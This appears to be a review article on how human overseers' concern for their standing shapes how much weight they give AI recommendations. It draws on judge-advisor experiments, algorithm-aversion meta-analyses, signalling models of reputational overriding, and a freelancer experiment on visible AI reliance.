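# How Overseers' Concern for Their Standing Changes the Weight They Give AI Recommendations

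## How advice-taking is measured and what a status concern is

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend decisions often leave the final decision to a human overseer, such as a doctor, a judge or a loan officer. Employers, colleagues, patients and courts judge how well overseers do their job. An overseer who cares about that judgement may give a recommendation more or less weight than it deserves, and psychologists and economists have designed experiments to find out which happens and when.

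Suppose a radiologist reads chest X-rays alongside an AI. She records her own reading, sees the AI's recommendation, and then signs off a final reading. The department logs every step, so her manager can look up how often she changed her reading to match the AI. If she rarely does, she may fear that frequent changes would make her look unable to read an X-ray by herself. But she may also be overconfident, or she may have noticed that the AI does badly on her kind of patient, and the log would look the same in each case. Telling these explanations apart requires a measure of how far she moves towards the AI's recommendation, a standard for how far she ought to move, and a way to vary whether her manager is paying attention, which is the hard part.

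### The judge-advisor system

Psychologists mostly study advice-taking with the judge-advisor system, an experimental set-up in which one person, the "judge", makes a decision after receiving advice that he or she is free to ignore. The judge makes a first estimate, receives the advisor's recommendation, and then makes a final estimate, which may be the same as the first (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025, *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*).

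Yaniv (2004) ran a typical version in *Receiving Other People's Advice*. He asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. After a student had answered all 15, the computer showed each question again with the student's own estimate (1905 in Yaniv's sample question) and an adviser's (1830), drawn at random from a pool of 50 earlier answers. The student then typed a final estimate. The students didn't learn the correct dates during the session, and Yaniv paid a small bonus for every final estimate more accurate than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well.

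The usual measure is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an overseer first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 46, she has moved 6 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and a weight of 1 means she fully adopted the advice.

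People occasionally move away from the advice, which would give a negative weight, but researchers usually record those cases as zero. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) points out that this raises the average weight slightly. A bigger problem is that an average of 0.3 can result from everybody moving three tenths of the way toward the advice, or from seven people in ten ignoring it and the other three adopting it completely. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) separated these responses in more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common overall, but in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised with it, and they seldom adopted it completely.

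Many overseers choose between categories, such as fracture or no fracture. Researchers then count decisions, because there is no numerical distance between the answers to take a fraction of. Reliance is how often a person changes an answer to match the AI's. An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation, and the override rate is the share of all recommendations that are overridden. Suppose the radiologist and the AI at first disagree on 100 of 1,000 scans, and she switches to the AI's answer on 30 of them. She relied on the AI in 30% of their disagreements, but her override rate is only 7%, because the 70 scans on which she kept her own answer are divided by all 1,000, including the 900 on which they agreed. A manager who saw only the 7% would probably think her far more deferential than one who saw only the 30%.

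### How much weight is right

Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how accurate the overseer and the AI are. Suppose that both give unbiased estimates, meaning that neither runs high or low on average, and that their errors are independent. If the overseer gives the AI a weight of w, the error in her final estimate is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the AI's error. The variance of that final error is

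(1 − w)² × human error variance + w² × AI error variance

and it is smallest when

w = human error variance / (human error variance + AI error variance).

With error standard deviations of 10 for the overseer and 5 for the AI, the variances are 100 and 25, and the best weight is 100/125, or 0.8. Other weights do worse, some of them much worse:

| Weight given to the AI | Standard deviation of the final error |
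|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5.0 |

Over-discounting means giving advice less weight than would make decisions most accurate, and over-deference means giving it more. With these numbers, over-discounting reduces accuracy much more. An overseer who simply copies the AI has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5.0, only slightly worse than the best mixture, while one who gives the AI a weight of 0.3 has an error of 7.2. If she averages 0.3 by copying the AI three times in ten and ignoring it the other seven, regardless of the case, her error is about 8.8.

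The conclusion reverses if the accuracies are swapped. When the AI has a standard deviation of 10 and the overseer has one of 5, the best weight on the AI's advice is 0.2, and copying the AI doubles the overseer's error from 5 to 10. A weight of 0.3 is right when the overseer has a standard deviation of 10 and the AI has one of about 15. So nobody can tell whether a weight is too low without knowing something about the accuracy of both the overseer and the AI.

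The assumption that the errors are independent is less likely to hold. An AI that learned from radiologists' past readings will probably share some of their mistakes, and it looks at the same image as the radiologist. When errors overlap, the best weight on the AI's estimate becomes (human variance − covariance) / (human variance + AI variance − 2 × covariance). If the standard deviations stay at 10 for the human and 5 for the AI, and the errors correlate at 0.5, the covariance is 25 and the best weight rises to 1, which means the overseer's own estimate adds nothing to the AI's.

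*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on belief updating, compares its results with a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz of how professional radiologists combine AI predictions with their own information. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance. According to the 2026 paper, Agarwal's team traced this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and neglecting the overlap between the predictions and what they already knew. Those errors could produce the log in the opening example even if her manager had no influence on her.

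### People favour their own view with nobody watching

Yaniv's students gave the advice a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. Their advisers were also students, so a weight near 0.5 would have been sensible. On the sample question, it would have produced an answer of 1867 or 1868, the midpoint of 1905 and 1830, and the canal opened in 1869. Psychologists use the term egocentric discounting for this pattern, in which people give their own view more weight than its accuracy warrants.

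Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants in all, and found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The true average may be lower, because they also found signs of publication bias, with studies that found low weights apparently missing from the literature. People moved 48% of the way toward the advice when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested high-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested low quality.

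In 111 of the 129 samples in the meta-analysis, participants dealt with their advisers through a computer, and most of the studies kept both sides anonymous. An experimenter would eventually read the data, but participants had no manager, colleague or patient to impress. A weight of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 is therefore what to expect from people with little or no reputation to protect.

Why people favour their own estimates is less settled. Yaniv proposed that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but can only guess at the adviser's. As this account predicts, he found that more knowledgeable students discounted the advice more. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested the idea by asking 99 people in the United States to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. On one question they secretly swapped the answers,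 so that a participant's real first estimate appeared as another person's advice and an arbitrary number appeared as the participant's own. The 76 people who did not notice leaned towards the number they believed to be theirs. If they had favoured their first estimates because they remembered good reasons for them, they should have leaned towards the "advice" instead. Three further experiments found the same pattern, and it was no weaker under time pressure, which leaves people little room to invent reasons after the fact.

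In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes concluded that neither inflated self-regard nor access to one's own reasons adequately explains why people overweight their own judgments. Participants overrated themselves relative to their advisers, but they discounted advice even after Soll and Mannes accounted for this.

The cleanest recent evidence comes from *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), which used artificial advisers and a task designed to exclude social influences. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial agent's answer and its confidence, and answered again. In the second of two experiments, Zonca and colleagues told participants in advance how accurate and how confident both they and the agent were. The agents were on average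 as accurate as the participant, so the natural benchmark for the weight given to their advice is 0.5, but the mean weight was 0.35. People discounted even an agent whose stated accuracy was 20 percentage points above theirs. These participants put their chance of being right at 63% on average but were right 47% of the time, and the more overconfident ones discounted more.

Discounting advice may also be reasonable, at least as a habit. Trouche and colleagues suggest that people evolved to be wary of what others tell them, since a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, by Jaquiery, similarly argues that participants would earn more in the laboratory by taking more advice, but they also have to live in a world where too much trust can do them serious harm. In one of Jaquiery's experiments, two advisers produced advice in the same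 way, but participants believed that one of them might sometimes mislead. Even when participants rated a piece of advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.48 if it came from the suspect adviser and 0.67 if it came from the trusted one. The experiment had only 17 participants after exclusions, though it replicated an earlier run. None of these explanations for discounting requires that anyone else be watching.

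### Whether AI advice gets more weight or less

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than the same advice from a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Researchers have found many cases of both.

In judge-advisor experiments with a correct answer, people usually give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people, a result called algorithm appreciation. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph and gave all of them the same advice, 163 pounds. People who believed the number came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, while those who believed it was other participants' average guess gave it 0.30. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked about 1,500 people across three experiments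 to estimate the size of crowds in photographs. Participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to the average of 5,000 people, especially when the crowd was hard to count. However, when the advice was double the true number, its weight fell by more than 14 percentage points if it was attributed to the algorithm and by 11 if it was attributed to people.

That fits an older idea that people turn against algorithms once they have seen them err. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues recently tried to produce this reaction by showing participants that an algorithm was good but imperfect, but they found appreciation instead in both studies.

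Aversion is more common when researchers ask people which source they prefer, or when the matter is personal. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. When either condition was missing, they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations. Another meta-analysis of similar size, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), puts consumers' average aversion at 0.21 standard deviations and attributes much of the variation to context and to how researchers run their studies. Aversion also seems to depend on whether people have to act on the advice. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a research summary from the American Marketing Association, reports that people who must decide whether to follow advice prefer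 it to come from a human, while bystanders who only rate the advice show no clear preference.

The newest experiments show small differences in how people act on AI and human advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants making forecasts gave a personal AI's advice a weight of 0.41 and a human expert's 0.44. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational and trustworthy than the human adviser, but donations were much the same in all three groups. People's stated views of AI advice are evidently a poor guide to the weight they give it.

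On current evidence, an overseer who estimates something with a checkable answer will probably give an AI's advice at least as much weight as a person's, but that can still be too little. The advice in Logg and colleagues' experiment, 163 pounds, was the average guess of 415 people and was one pound off the truth. The best weight was therefore close to 1, but even the group that relied on it more gave it only 0.45. Logg and colleagues also found that experienced professionals, who have a position to keep up, used algorithmic advice less than lay people did.

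### Looking competent, looking diligent and avoiding blame

A status concern, or image concern, is a person's wish for others to think well of them, whether or not money depends on it. Those others are the observers, such as a manager, a colleague, a patient, a juror or a voter. How an overseer behaves depends on what exactly they want the observers to think.

She may want to look competent, and how this affects her depends on what observers can see. If her manager sees only the accuracy of her final readings, she looks most competent by being right, so the concern pushes her towards the error-minimising weight. But it can push her away from that weight if the manager also sees when she changes a reading, because by changing it she concedes that her first reading was worse than the AI's.

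Wanting to look diligent is different from wanting to look skilled. An overseer may not mind if people think her skill is ordinary, as long as nobody thinks she approves recommendations without checking them. She might spend longer on a case than it needs, write more comments, or occasionally reject a recommendation to show that she read it. Asking for advice can also be a way to look careful. Yaniv cites research by Kennedy, Kleinmuntz and Peecher on accountants, who sought advice on complex audits partly for appearances and to make their decisions easier to justify.

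An overseer who wants to avoid blame considers which decision she would rather defend if something went wrong, for example at an inquiry into a missed tumour. Following a recommendation may give her reputational cover, meaning that observers blame her less for a bad outcome because she did what the AI recommended. The idea that advice spreads responsibility is an old one in this field, and Schultze and colleagues list it among the uses of advice that have nothing to do with accuracy. The wish to avoid blame can conflict with the wish to look skilled, even over a single scan. A radiologist who switches to the AI's reading may look slightly less skilled but have some protection from blame if the patient later turns out to be ill.

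A career concern is an image concern that arises because pay, promotion or rehiring depends on how able one seems, as it does for a radiologist on a short contract. A retired radiologist who reviews scans for a charity has no career concern, but she may still hate to look foolish in front of younger colleagues. An employer can change a pay rule but has much less control over embarrassment, so the distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Pay for accuracy is different from both, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The students in Yaniv's study, for example, earned their bonus by getting dates right.

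Concern for self-image is also distinct from concern for status. Bailey and colleagues mention that some people may discount advice because taking it would lower their opinion of themselves. That motive can operate even when nobody is watching, so it belongs with the ordinary causes of discounting.

### Changing the audience and nothing else

People in laboratories give advice too little weight even when they are anonymous, so a low weight alone is not evidence of an image concern. A low weight in a hospital log is not evidence by itself either, because radiologists whose managers watch them closely may also have harder cases, a worse AI or more experience than other radiologists.

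To isolate status concern, an experimenter has to change who is watching while holding fixed the cases, the recommendations, what participants know about the AI's accuracy, and what they earn for being right. Logg and colleagues' photograph study is a good template. It kept the number at 163 pounds and changed the label. A test of status concern would keep both the same and randomly assign whether a manager will see a participant's revisions, as several recent experiments with AI advice have done.

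Suppose the best weight is 0.8, as in the worked example, and overseers give the AI 0.45 in private and 0.30 in front of a manager. The audience then accounts for 0.15 of the 0.50 shortfall, and ordinary discounting accounts for the other 0.35. If they give it 0.30 in both conditions, they over-discount the AI severely, but there is no sign that the audience contributes. If the weight instead rises from 0.45 in private to 0.60 in front of the manager, the image concern is real and improves the decisions, cutting the standard deviation of the final error from 5.9 to 5.0.

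An audience can also change the first estimate, because people who know that a manager will look may try harder from the start. If that effort cut the overseer's error standard deviation from 10 to 7, the best weight on the AI would drop from 0.8 to about 0.66, and some of the fall in her weight of advice would be good judgement. An experimenter can guard against this by collecting the first estimates before participants learn who will see their revisions.

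## Why overriding an AI can make a person look skilled

An overseer who wants to look skilled may have a reason to override an AI even when she suspects it is right. Skilled people have better grounds for keeping their own view when they disagree with advice than less skilled people do. Observers who know this will tend to take an override as a sign of skill, so less skilled people can gain by overriding too. Economists call choosing an action partly for what it leads others to believe signalling. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be overconfident or to dislike machines, so it differs from the ordinary discounting of advice that people show when they are alone.

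### Contradicting advice to look able

Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, worked out this argument for decision makers with human advisers. Her decision makers know their own ability and care about both the outcome and seeming able. She found that they contradict recommendations more often than accuracy justifies, which economists call anti-herding. Some don't consult an adviser even though the advice is free. Even an adviser who cares only about the outcome will slant his recommendation, because he expects the decision maker to go against it.

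These results don't require rivalry, such as a manager's fear that she might lose her job to a clever deputy if she follows his advice. Levy (2000), in *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns*, had already obtained them without any competition between decision makers and advisers for wages or a future job. The argument can therefore apply to an overseer who doesn't see the AI as a rival.

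The mechanism is easiest to follow in Levy (2005), in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, where the "advice" is a body of earlier court decisions. A judge reads the law correctly with probability t, which lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and only she knows what it is. Earlier decisions point to the right answer with probability q. If her own reading disagrees with them, the chance that they are right is

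(1 − t)q / [(1 − t)q + t(1 − q)]

and this is below one half only when t is greater than q. A judge who cared only about being right would therefore contradict earlier decisions only if she were more accurate than they are. When q is 0.8 and ability is spread evenly over the range, that is two judges in five. Judges who want a reputation for ability contradict earlier decisions more often than they should, because doing so makes them look like one of the two.

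The weakest judges hold back, though, because contradicting earlier decisions makes an appeal more likely, and a higher court may then expose their mistake. Levy found that judges decide more efficiently when the people who promote them learn the right answer only through appeals than when those people can work it out in every case. This is because appeals focus scrutiny on judges who contradict earlier decisions, whereas evaluators who always know the right answer check every judge equally.

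### A worker, a manager and an algorithm

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, put an algorithm in the adviser's place. A worker forecasts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur, for example whether a company's cash flow will rise or fall. He is either high-skill or low-skill, with equal probability, and he knows which. He has a private hunch, which is right with probability vH if he is high-skill and vL if he is low-skill. The algorithm is right with probability α (alpha), and its accuracy lies between the two:

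½ < vL < α < vH

The manager sees the algorithm's recommendation, the worker's final forecast and, later, the outcome, but never the worker's hunch. From what she sees, she estimates the probability that the worker is high-skill. That probability stands for the worker's future wage, and this career concern is his only motive.

Without the algorithm, the worker would report his hunch, because he can look skilled only by being right and the hunch is his best guess. With the algorithm, efficiency requires a high-skill worker to always report his hunch and a low-skill worker to always report the algorithm's recommendation. In Weitzner's numerical example, a low-skill worker's hunch is right 55% of the time (vL), the algorithm is right 60% of the time (α), and a high-skill worker's hunch is right 62% of the time (vH). When the worker and the algorithm disagree, the hunch is right 45% of the time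 if he is low-skill and 52% if he is high-skill, so only the high-skill worker should report it.

But workers who care about their reputations will not use the algorithm efficiently. If they did, only high-skill workers would ever override it, so the manager would take any override as proof of skill, even one that turned out to be wrong. In the example, she would put the chance that a worker is high-skill at 38% if he followed the algorithm and was right (0.62/1.62), 28% if he followed it and was wrong (0.38/1.38), and 100% if he overrode it. Every worker would then want to override every recommendation, including the ones he agreed with, and an override would no longer be proof of skill. Efficient use of the algorithm is therefore not an equilibrium, meaning a state in which nobody gains by behaving differently given what everyone expects.

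### How often the low-skill worker overrides

The equilibrium that Weitzner found lies between these extremes. High-skill workers always report their hunch. Low-skill workers report it when it agrees with the algorithm, and when it disagrees they follow the algorithm with probability γ (gamma) and override it otherwise. The manager knows all this, and her belief that a worker is high-skill depends on what he did and how it turned out:

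- after an override that was right, vH / [vH + (1 − γ)vL]
- after an override that was wrong, (1 − vH) / [(1 − vH) + (1 − γ)(1 − vL)]
- after following and being right, vH / [vH + vL + γ(1 − vL)]
- after following and being wrong, (1 − vH) / [(1 − vH) + (1 − vL) + γvL]

In each expression, the numerator is the share of high-skill workers who end up in that position, and the denominator adds the share of low-skill workers who do. If low-skill workers rarely override, γ is high and an override is impressive, so they want to override more. If they nearly always override, an override impresses nobody and they would gain more from being right. Exactly one value of γ leaves a low-skill worker who disagrees with the algorithm indifferent between overriding and following it. If some of his hunches are slightly stronger than others, he can override on the stronger ones instead of choosing at random,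 and the result is essentially the same.

In the example, γ is about 0.015. Low-skill workers override the algorithm in more than 98% of their disagreements with it. The average accuracy of the forecasts is

½[vH + γα + (1 − γ)vL]

which comes to about 0.585. The algorithm alone would have achieved 0.60, and efficient use would have achieved 0.61. So the firm has a useful algorithm and some workers who can improve on it, and it still gets worse forecasts than if it had sent everyone home.

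γ is so close to zero because the two kinds of worker are almost equally accurate, so the manager learns very little from a single forecast. The table shows her beliefs in this example and in a second one where the gap in skill is much wider (vL of 0.55, α of 0.75 and vH of 0.90).

| What the worker did | Chance he is high-skill, narrow gap | Chance he is high-skill, wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode and was right | 53.4% | 75.0% |
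| Followed and was right | 52.7% | 54.4% |
| Overrode and was wrong | 46.2% | 28.9% |
| Followed and was wrong | 45.3% | 12.5% |

With the narrow gap, being wrong lowers a worker's reputation by only about seven percentage points, and overriding raises his chance of being wrong by ten points. The expected loss is under one point, so a reputational gain of under one point from overriding is enough to offset it. With the wide gap, a mistake is much stronger evidence of low skill, and low-skill workers follow the algorithm in 45% of disagreements. The example with γ of 0.015 is therefore an extreme case, not a forecast of how often real overseers override.

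In both columns, a worker looks least skilled when he follows the algorithm and is wrong. But following may protect him from blame, and in models of following the crowd, a person who is wrong along with others looks better than one who is wrong alone.

An algorithm's value to the firm is the accuracy it adds to what the workers would achieve without it, which in Weitzner's model is ½(α − vL)γ. Under efficient use γ would be 1, so γ is the share of the possible benefit that the firm gets. In his example, the algorithm could add 2.5 percentage points of accuracy but adds less than 0.05. A firm that had to pay for the algorithm probably wouldn't buy it, and might conclude that it was useless.

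### Why people override a less accurate algorithm more

Low-skill workers override more when the algorithm is less accurate, even though they should follow it every time if α is even slightly above vL. The next table keeps the wide gap in skill (0.55 and 0.90) and changes only the algorithm's accuracy.

| Accuracy of the algorithm alone | How often low-skill workers follow it in a disagreement | Accuracy of workers with the algorithm | Accuracy under efficient use |
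|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 24% | 0.737 | 0.775 |
| 0.75 | 45% | 0.770 | 0.825 |
| 0.85 | 62% | 0.818 | 0.875 |

Weitzner gives two reasons. A less accurate algorithm is more often wrong when the worker disagrees with it, so overriding it is less risky. High-skill workers also disagree with it more often, so overriding it becomes a better signal of skill. The first reason is sound, but the second has no effect in his equations, because the manager judges the worker after learning the outcome and α does not appear in the four beliefs above. The second reason could matter where managers form an opinion before anyone knows who was right.

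The workers in the table override a better algorithm less often, but each override does more damage, and the loss compared with efficient use grows from 3.8 percentage points to 5.7. With an algorithm at 0.85, the workers are again less accurate than the algorithm they oversee. That can happen only when the average accuracy of the workers' own hunches, ½(vL + vH), is below the algorithm's accuracy, α. The inequality sign in Weitzner's Proposition 5 is reversed, but his wording and example make the intended direction clear. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that the workers will be less accurate than the algorithm. Their average in the table is 0.725, so the condition also holds for the algorithm at 0.75, but there the workers are still slightly more accurate.

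The same argument holds when the worker forecasts a number instead of answering yes or no. The manager can compare that number with the algorithm's, and a high-skill worker will be confident enough to move further away from it. In judge-advisor system terms, a low weight of advice would then make the worker look skilled.

### Not asking in the first place

Before a person can override an AI, they have to consult it. Dai and Singh (2020), in *Conspicuous by Its Absence*, modeled this choice for doctors deciding whether to run a diagnostic test, which in their definition includes AI tools. Each doctor is either more or less able, and the other doctors who send her patients can see whether she ran the test. Unlike the worker in the algorithm model, she cares about the patient as well as her reputation. They found that whenever the doctors' choices reveal their ability, the more able doctor skips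 the test and the less able one runs it.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that 40% of a certain group of patients are ill. Missing the illness costs a patient 20 units compared with catching it, a false alarm costs 10, and the test costs 1 and is never wrong. The abler doctor is right 90% of the time without the test. Her mistakes would cost the average patient

0.1 × (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10) = 1.4

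so she should run it. But if being thought able is worth 1 unit to her, and she gives that the same weight as the patient's welfare, she will skip it, because the patient loses only 0.4 on average. The less able doctor is right 60% of the time, and her mistakes would cost 5.6. She runs the test and accepts what it does to her reputation. The patients of the better doctor end up worse off than the patients of the worse one.

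Dai and Singh show that this reversal happens whenever the test costs less than the expected harm from the more skilled doctor's mistakes. Making the test cheaper does not help by itself, because the more skilled doctor skips it to protect her reputation, and skipping a test that nearly everyone should run is an especially clear signal of skill. This is a problem for AI tools, which cost very little to consult. One medical expert interviewed by Dai and Singh had seen senior doctors skip tests required by protocol in front of trainees.

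Abler doctors skip tests to set themselves apart only when their wish to look able is moderately strong. In the invented example, a reputation worth less than about 0.4 units is too small to tempt the abler doctor. If it is worth more than 4, the less able doctor skips the test too, so skipping no longer distinguishes them. Dai and Singh also found that paying doctors to run tests, or making them worry more about lawsuits, can backfire. Either may discourage less able doctors from skipping, which keeps skipping useful as a sign of ability.

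The argument assumes that the test always reveals the truth, which is a weak point when the test is an AI. A real AI makes mistakes, so an able doctor sometimes has a good reason not to use it, and her colleagues can't tell whether she skipped it for that reason or to look skilled. Many AI tools also run on every case whether or not the doctor asks, so overriding them is the only way left for her to signal her skill.

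Catonini and Stepanov (2019), in *Reputation and Information Aggregation*, found that some concern for reputation can be useful when a manager's advisers are people. A manager with no such concern always asks for advice, so her advisers learn nothing from being asked. If one answer already looks likely, they play safe and repeat it. A manager who is a little reluctant to ask does so mainly when her own information casts doubt on that answer. Her advisers can infer this doubt, so they report what they really think. This benefit arises because advisers have their own reputations to protect or find it burdensome to gather information. If an AI tool gives the same output however often people consult it, reluctance to consult it has only drawbacks.

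They also found that better advisers can make a manager who cares a lot about her reputation less willing to ask for advice. If the advice is so good that anyone would follow it, a correct decision doesn't show that she is skilled. Improving an AI could therefore make people who are anxious about their standing less likely to consult it, even though they would override it less when they did.

### Where the argument is weakest

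Much of Weitzner's argument depends on the assumption that workers know how skilled they are. *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999) compared managers who have private information about their own ability with managers who have none. Those with none copied others, and those with enough contradicted others too often. This makes sense because contradicting advice shows confidence, which is evidence of skill only if the person has some basis for it. A radiologist in her first month has little basis for confidence, so the motive to override an AI to look skilled should be weaker in her than in a colleague with ten years of feedback.

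People also misjudge their own skill, as the overconfident participants in Zonca and colleagues' dot experiment did. A low-skill worker who believes he is high-skill will override the algorithm whenever he disagrees with it, and his record will look the same to a manager as that of someone overriding for show. A high override rate among weak performers is therefore consistent with both signalling and overconfidence. Weitzner cites a study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, but he accepts that some of this could be simple error.

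The same study suggests that about one judge in ten does better than the algorithm, whereas half the workers in the model do. The argument still holds if only a tenth of workers are high-skill, but the losses are larger. With accuracies of 0.55 for low-skill workers, 0.75 for the algorithm and 0.90 for high-skill workers, low-skill workers follow the algorithm in 37% of disagreements, down from 45% when half of workers are high-skill. They also make up nine-tenths of workers instead of half. Average accuracy falls to about 0.65, ten percentage points below the algorithm alone.

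The manager must also be able to see the algorithm's recommendation. Otherwise she couldn't compare the worker's forecast with it, and the worker could impress her only by being right. Weitzner doubts that firms could keep the recommendation private, partly because the people who maintain an algorithm need to see what it produces. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) provides some evidence that visibility matters. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases when an evaluator could see them relying on it and in 30.5% when the evaluator could not.

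Perhaps the most restrictive condition is that decisions have to be fairly rare. A manager who sees hundreds of forecasts and their outcomes can measure a worker's accuracy directly, and then overriding for show only damages the worker's record. Weitzner therefore suggests applications such as cash-flow forecasts and investment decisions. The argument may also apply to radiologists, even though they read far more cases than a treasurer makes forecasts, because their managers may not learn for years, if ever, whether a reading was right. It probably applies best to overseers whose mistakes are discovered late or rarely.

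### When no human is better than the AI

Weitzner leaves out the case of an algorithm that beats every worker, on the grounds that the firm would not need the worker's information. Organisations may keep a human overseer anyway, and his equations still work if α is set above vH. If the algorithm has an accuracy of 0.95 and low- and high-skill workers have accuracies of 0.55 and 0.90, a high-skill worker who disagrees with the algorithm is right only 32% of the time, so every worker should always follow it.

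That efficient outcome, which was impossible before, can now be an equilibrium. If everyone follows the algorithm, the manager learns nothing about anyone's skill. As long as an isolated override would not impress her, nobody has a reason to try one.

However, the old equilibrium still exists, even though the better AI removes the justification for overriding. A low-skill worker who overrides this algorithm is right only 6% of the time, so overriding is a much bigger gamble for him than for a high-skill worker and can still signal skill. If the manager expects high-skill workers to override, they will. Low-skill workers then imitate them in 26% of their disagreements with the algorithm, and average accuracy is 0.87 instead of 0.95. That loss of almost eight points is larger than any in the earlier table.

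A manager has little reason to pay more for forecasting skill that no longer improves the forecasts. If she stops rewarding it, workers have no career reason to display it by overriding the AI. But she may still value the skill for other work, such as cases the AI does not cover, and some people want to look skilled even if no one pays them for it.

A manager who could see each worker's honest first answer, given before the worker knew the AI's recommendation, would identify the skilled workers by how often they agreed with the AI. With an AI this accurate, a high-skill worker's first answer differs from the recommendation in 14% of cases and a low-skill worker's in about 46%, mostly because the worker is wrong.

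## What happens when reliance on AI is visible

The signalling argument predicts that people will override an AI more often when an evaluator can see how often they follow it. David Almog, a researcher at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, tested this in July 2025 and describes the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*. He hired freelancers for a real job and varied only whether their evaluator would see how much they relied on the AI. Those whose reliance was visible followed a good AI less often and got more answers wrong.

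### A short job with a chance of more work

Almog registered an employer called BuildingAI on Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers. He hired 450 people in the United States with experience in data annotation (labelling material used to train AI systems) or similar work, and 449 let him use their data. The job took about 30 minutes and paid $10. Workers knew that the company would invite 30% of them back to do the job again for $20, and that a human resources (HR) specialist's assessment would guide the choice.

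Each worker sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle or truck. After each one, the worker saw an AI's answer. If it was different, the worker could keep the first answer or switch to the AI's, but could not choose a third. Almog told everyone, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time and that it might do well on images people find hard but miss some easy ones. No worker's first answers were more accurate than the AI's.

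He then assigned the workers at random to three groups of about 150. Workers in the private group knew that the HR specialist would see only what percentage of their final answers were correct. Those in the public group knew that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's. Workers in the third group knew the same as the public group, but they also read a message meant to reassure them.

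The experiment gave workers unusually little reason to worry about how reliance would look. They all knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate each person would be in another session of the same task with the same AI. A manager in an ordinary job might take heavy reliance as a sign that someone would struggle with other work, but this job consisted of a single task. Almog also fixed the number of second jobs in advance, so that workers would be less afraid of showing that the AI could replace them.

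Scoring higher modestly raised a worker's chance of a second job, from 22% for the lowest-scoring tenth of each group to 40% for the highest-scoring tenth. Workers didn't know the formula linking scores to these chances, and their answers to a later survey suggest they simply tried to do as well as possible.

### When a worker should switch

*Barriers to AI Adoption* gives a rule for when a worker should switch to the AI's answer. Suppose that a worker thinks her first answer is right with probability p, and that the AI is right with probability κ. If the evaluator sees only her accuracy, the worker should switch whenever p is below κ.

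Now suppose that the evaluator also sees her reliance and dislikes it. The evaluator adds one point to her score for each percentage point of accuracy and takes off λ (lambda) points for each percentage point of reliance. If she switches on one image, her expected accuracy changes by κ − p and her record shows one more switch, so her score changes in proportion to

(κ − p) − λ

This is positive only when p is below κ − λ. The penalty therefore lowers her cutoff from κ to κ − λ. If the score S depends on accuracy a and reliance r in some more complicated way, λ is the amount of accuracy that would make up for one more unit of reliance:

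λ = −(∂S/∂r) / (∂S/∂a)

An evaluator who likes to see people use AI has a negative λ, which raises the cutoff above κ. The table shows what a worker should do when κ is 0.85 and λ is 0, 0.10 or −0.10.

| Her confidence in her first answer | Reliance hidden (cutoff 0.85) | Evaluator penalises reliance (cutoff 0.75) | Evaluator rewards reliance (cutoff 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Switch | Switch | Switch |
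| 80% | Switch | Keep | Switch |
| 90% | Keep | Keep | Switch |

The penalty changes her decision only when she is between 75% and 85% sure of her answer. At 80%, switching would gain her five percentage points of accuracy, but she keeps her answer because the penalty for switching is worth ten. At 70%, she switches because the gain is 15 points, which is more than the penalty. The reward leads her to make a different mistake, dropping an answer she is 90% sure of for one that is 85% likely to be right.

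In this model, accuracy falls whether the evaluator penalises or rewards reliance, because a worker whose reliance is hidden already uses the best cutoff. But if ordinary discounting already makes a real worker's cutoff too low, a small reward for reliance would make her more accurate.

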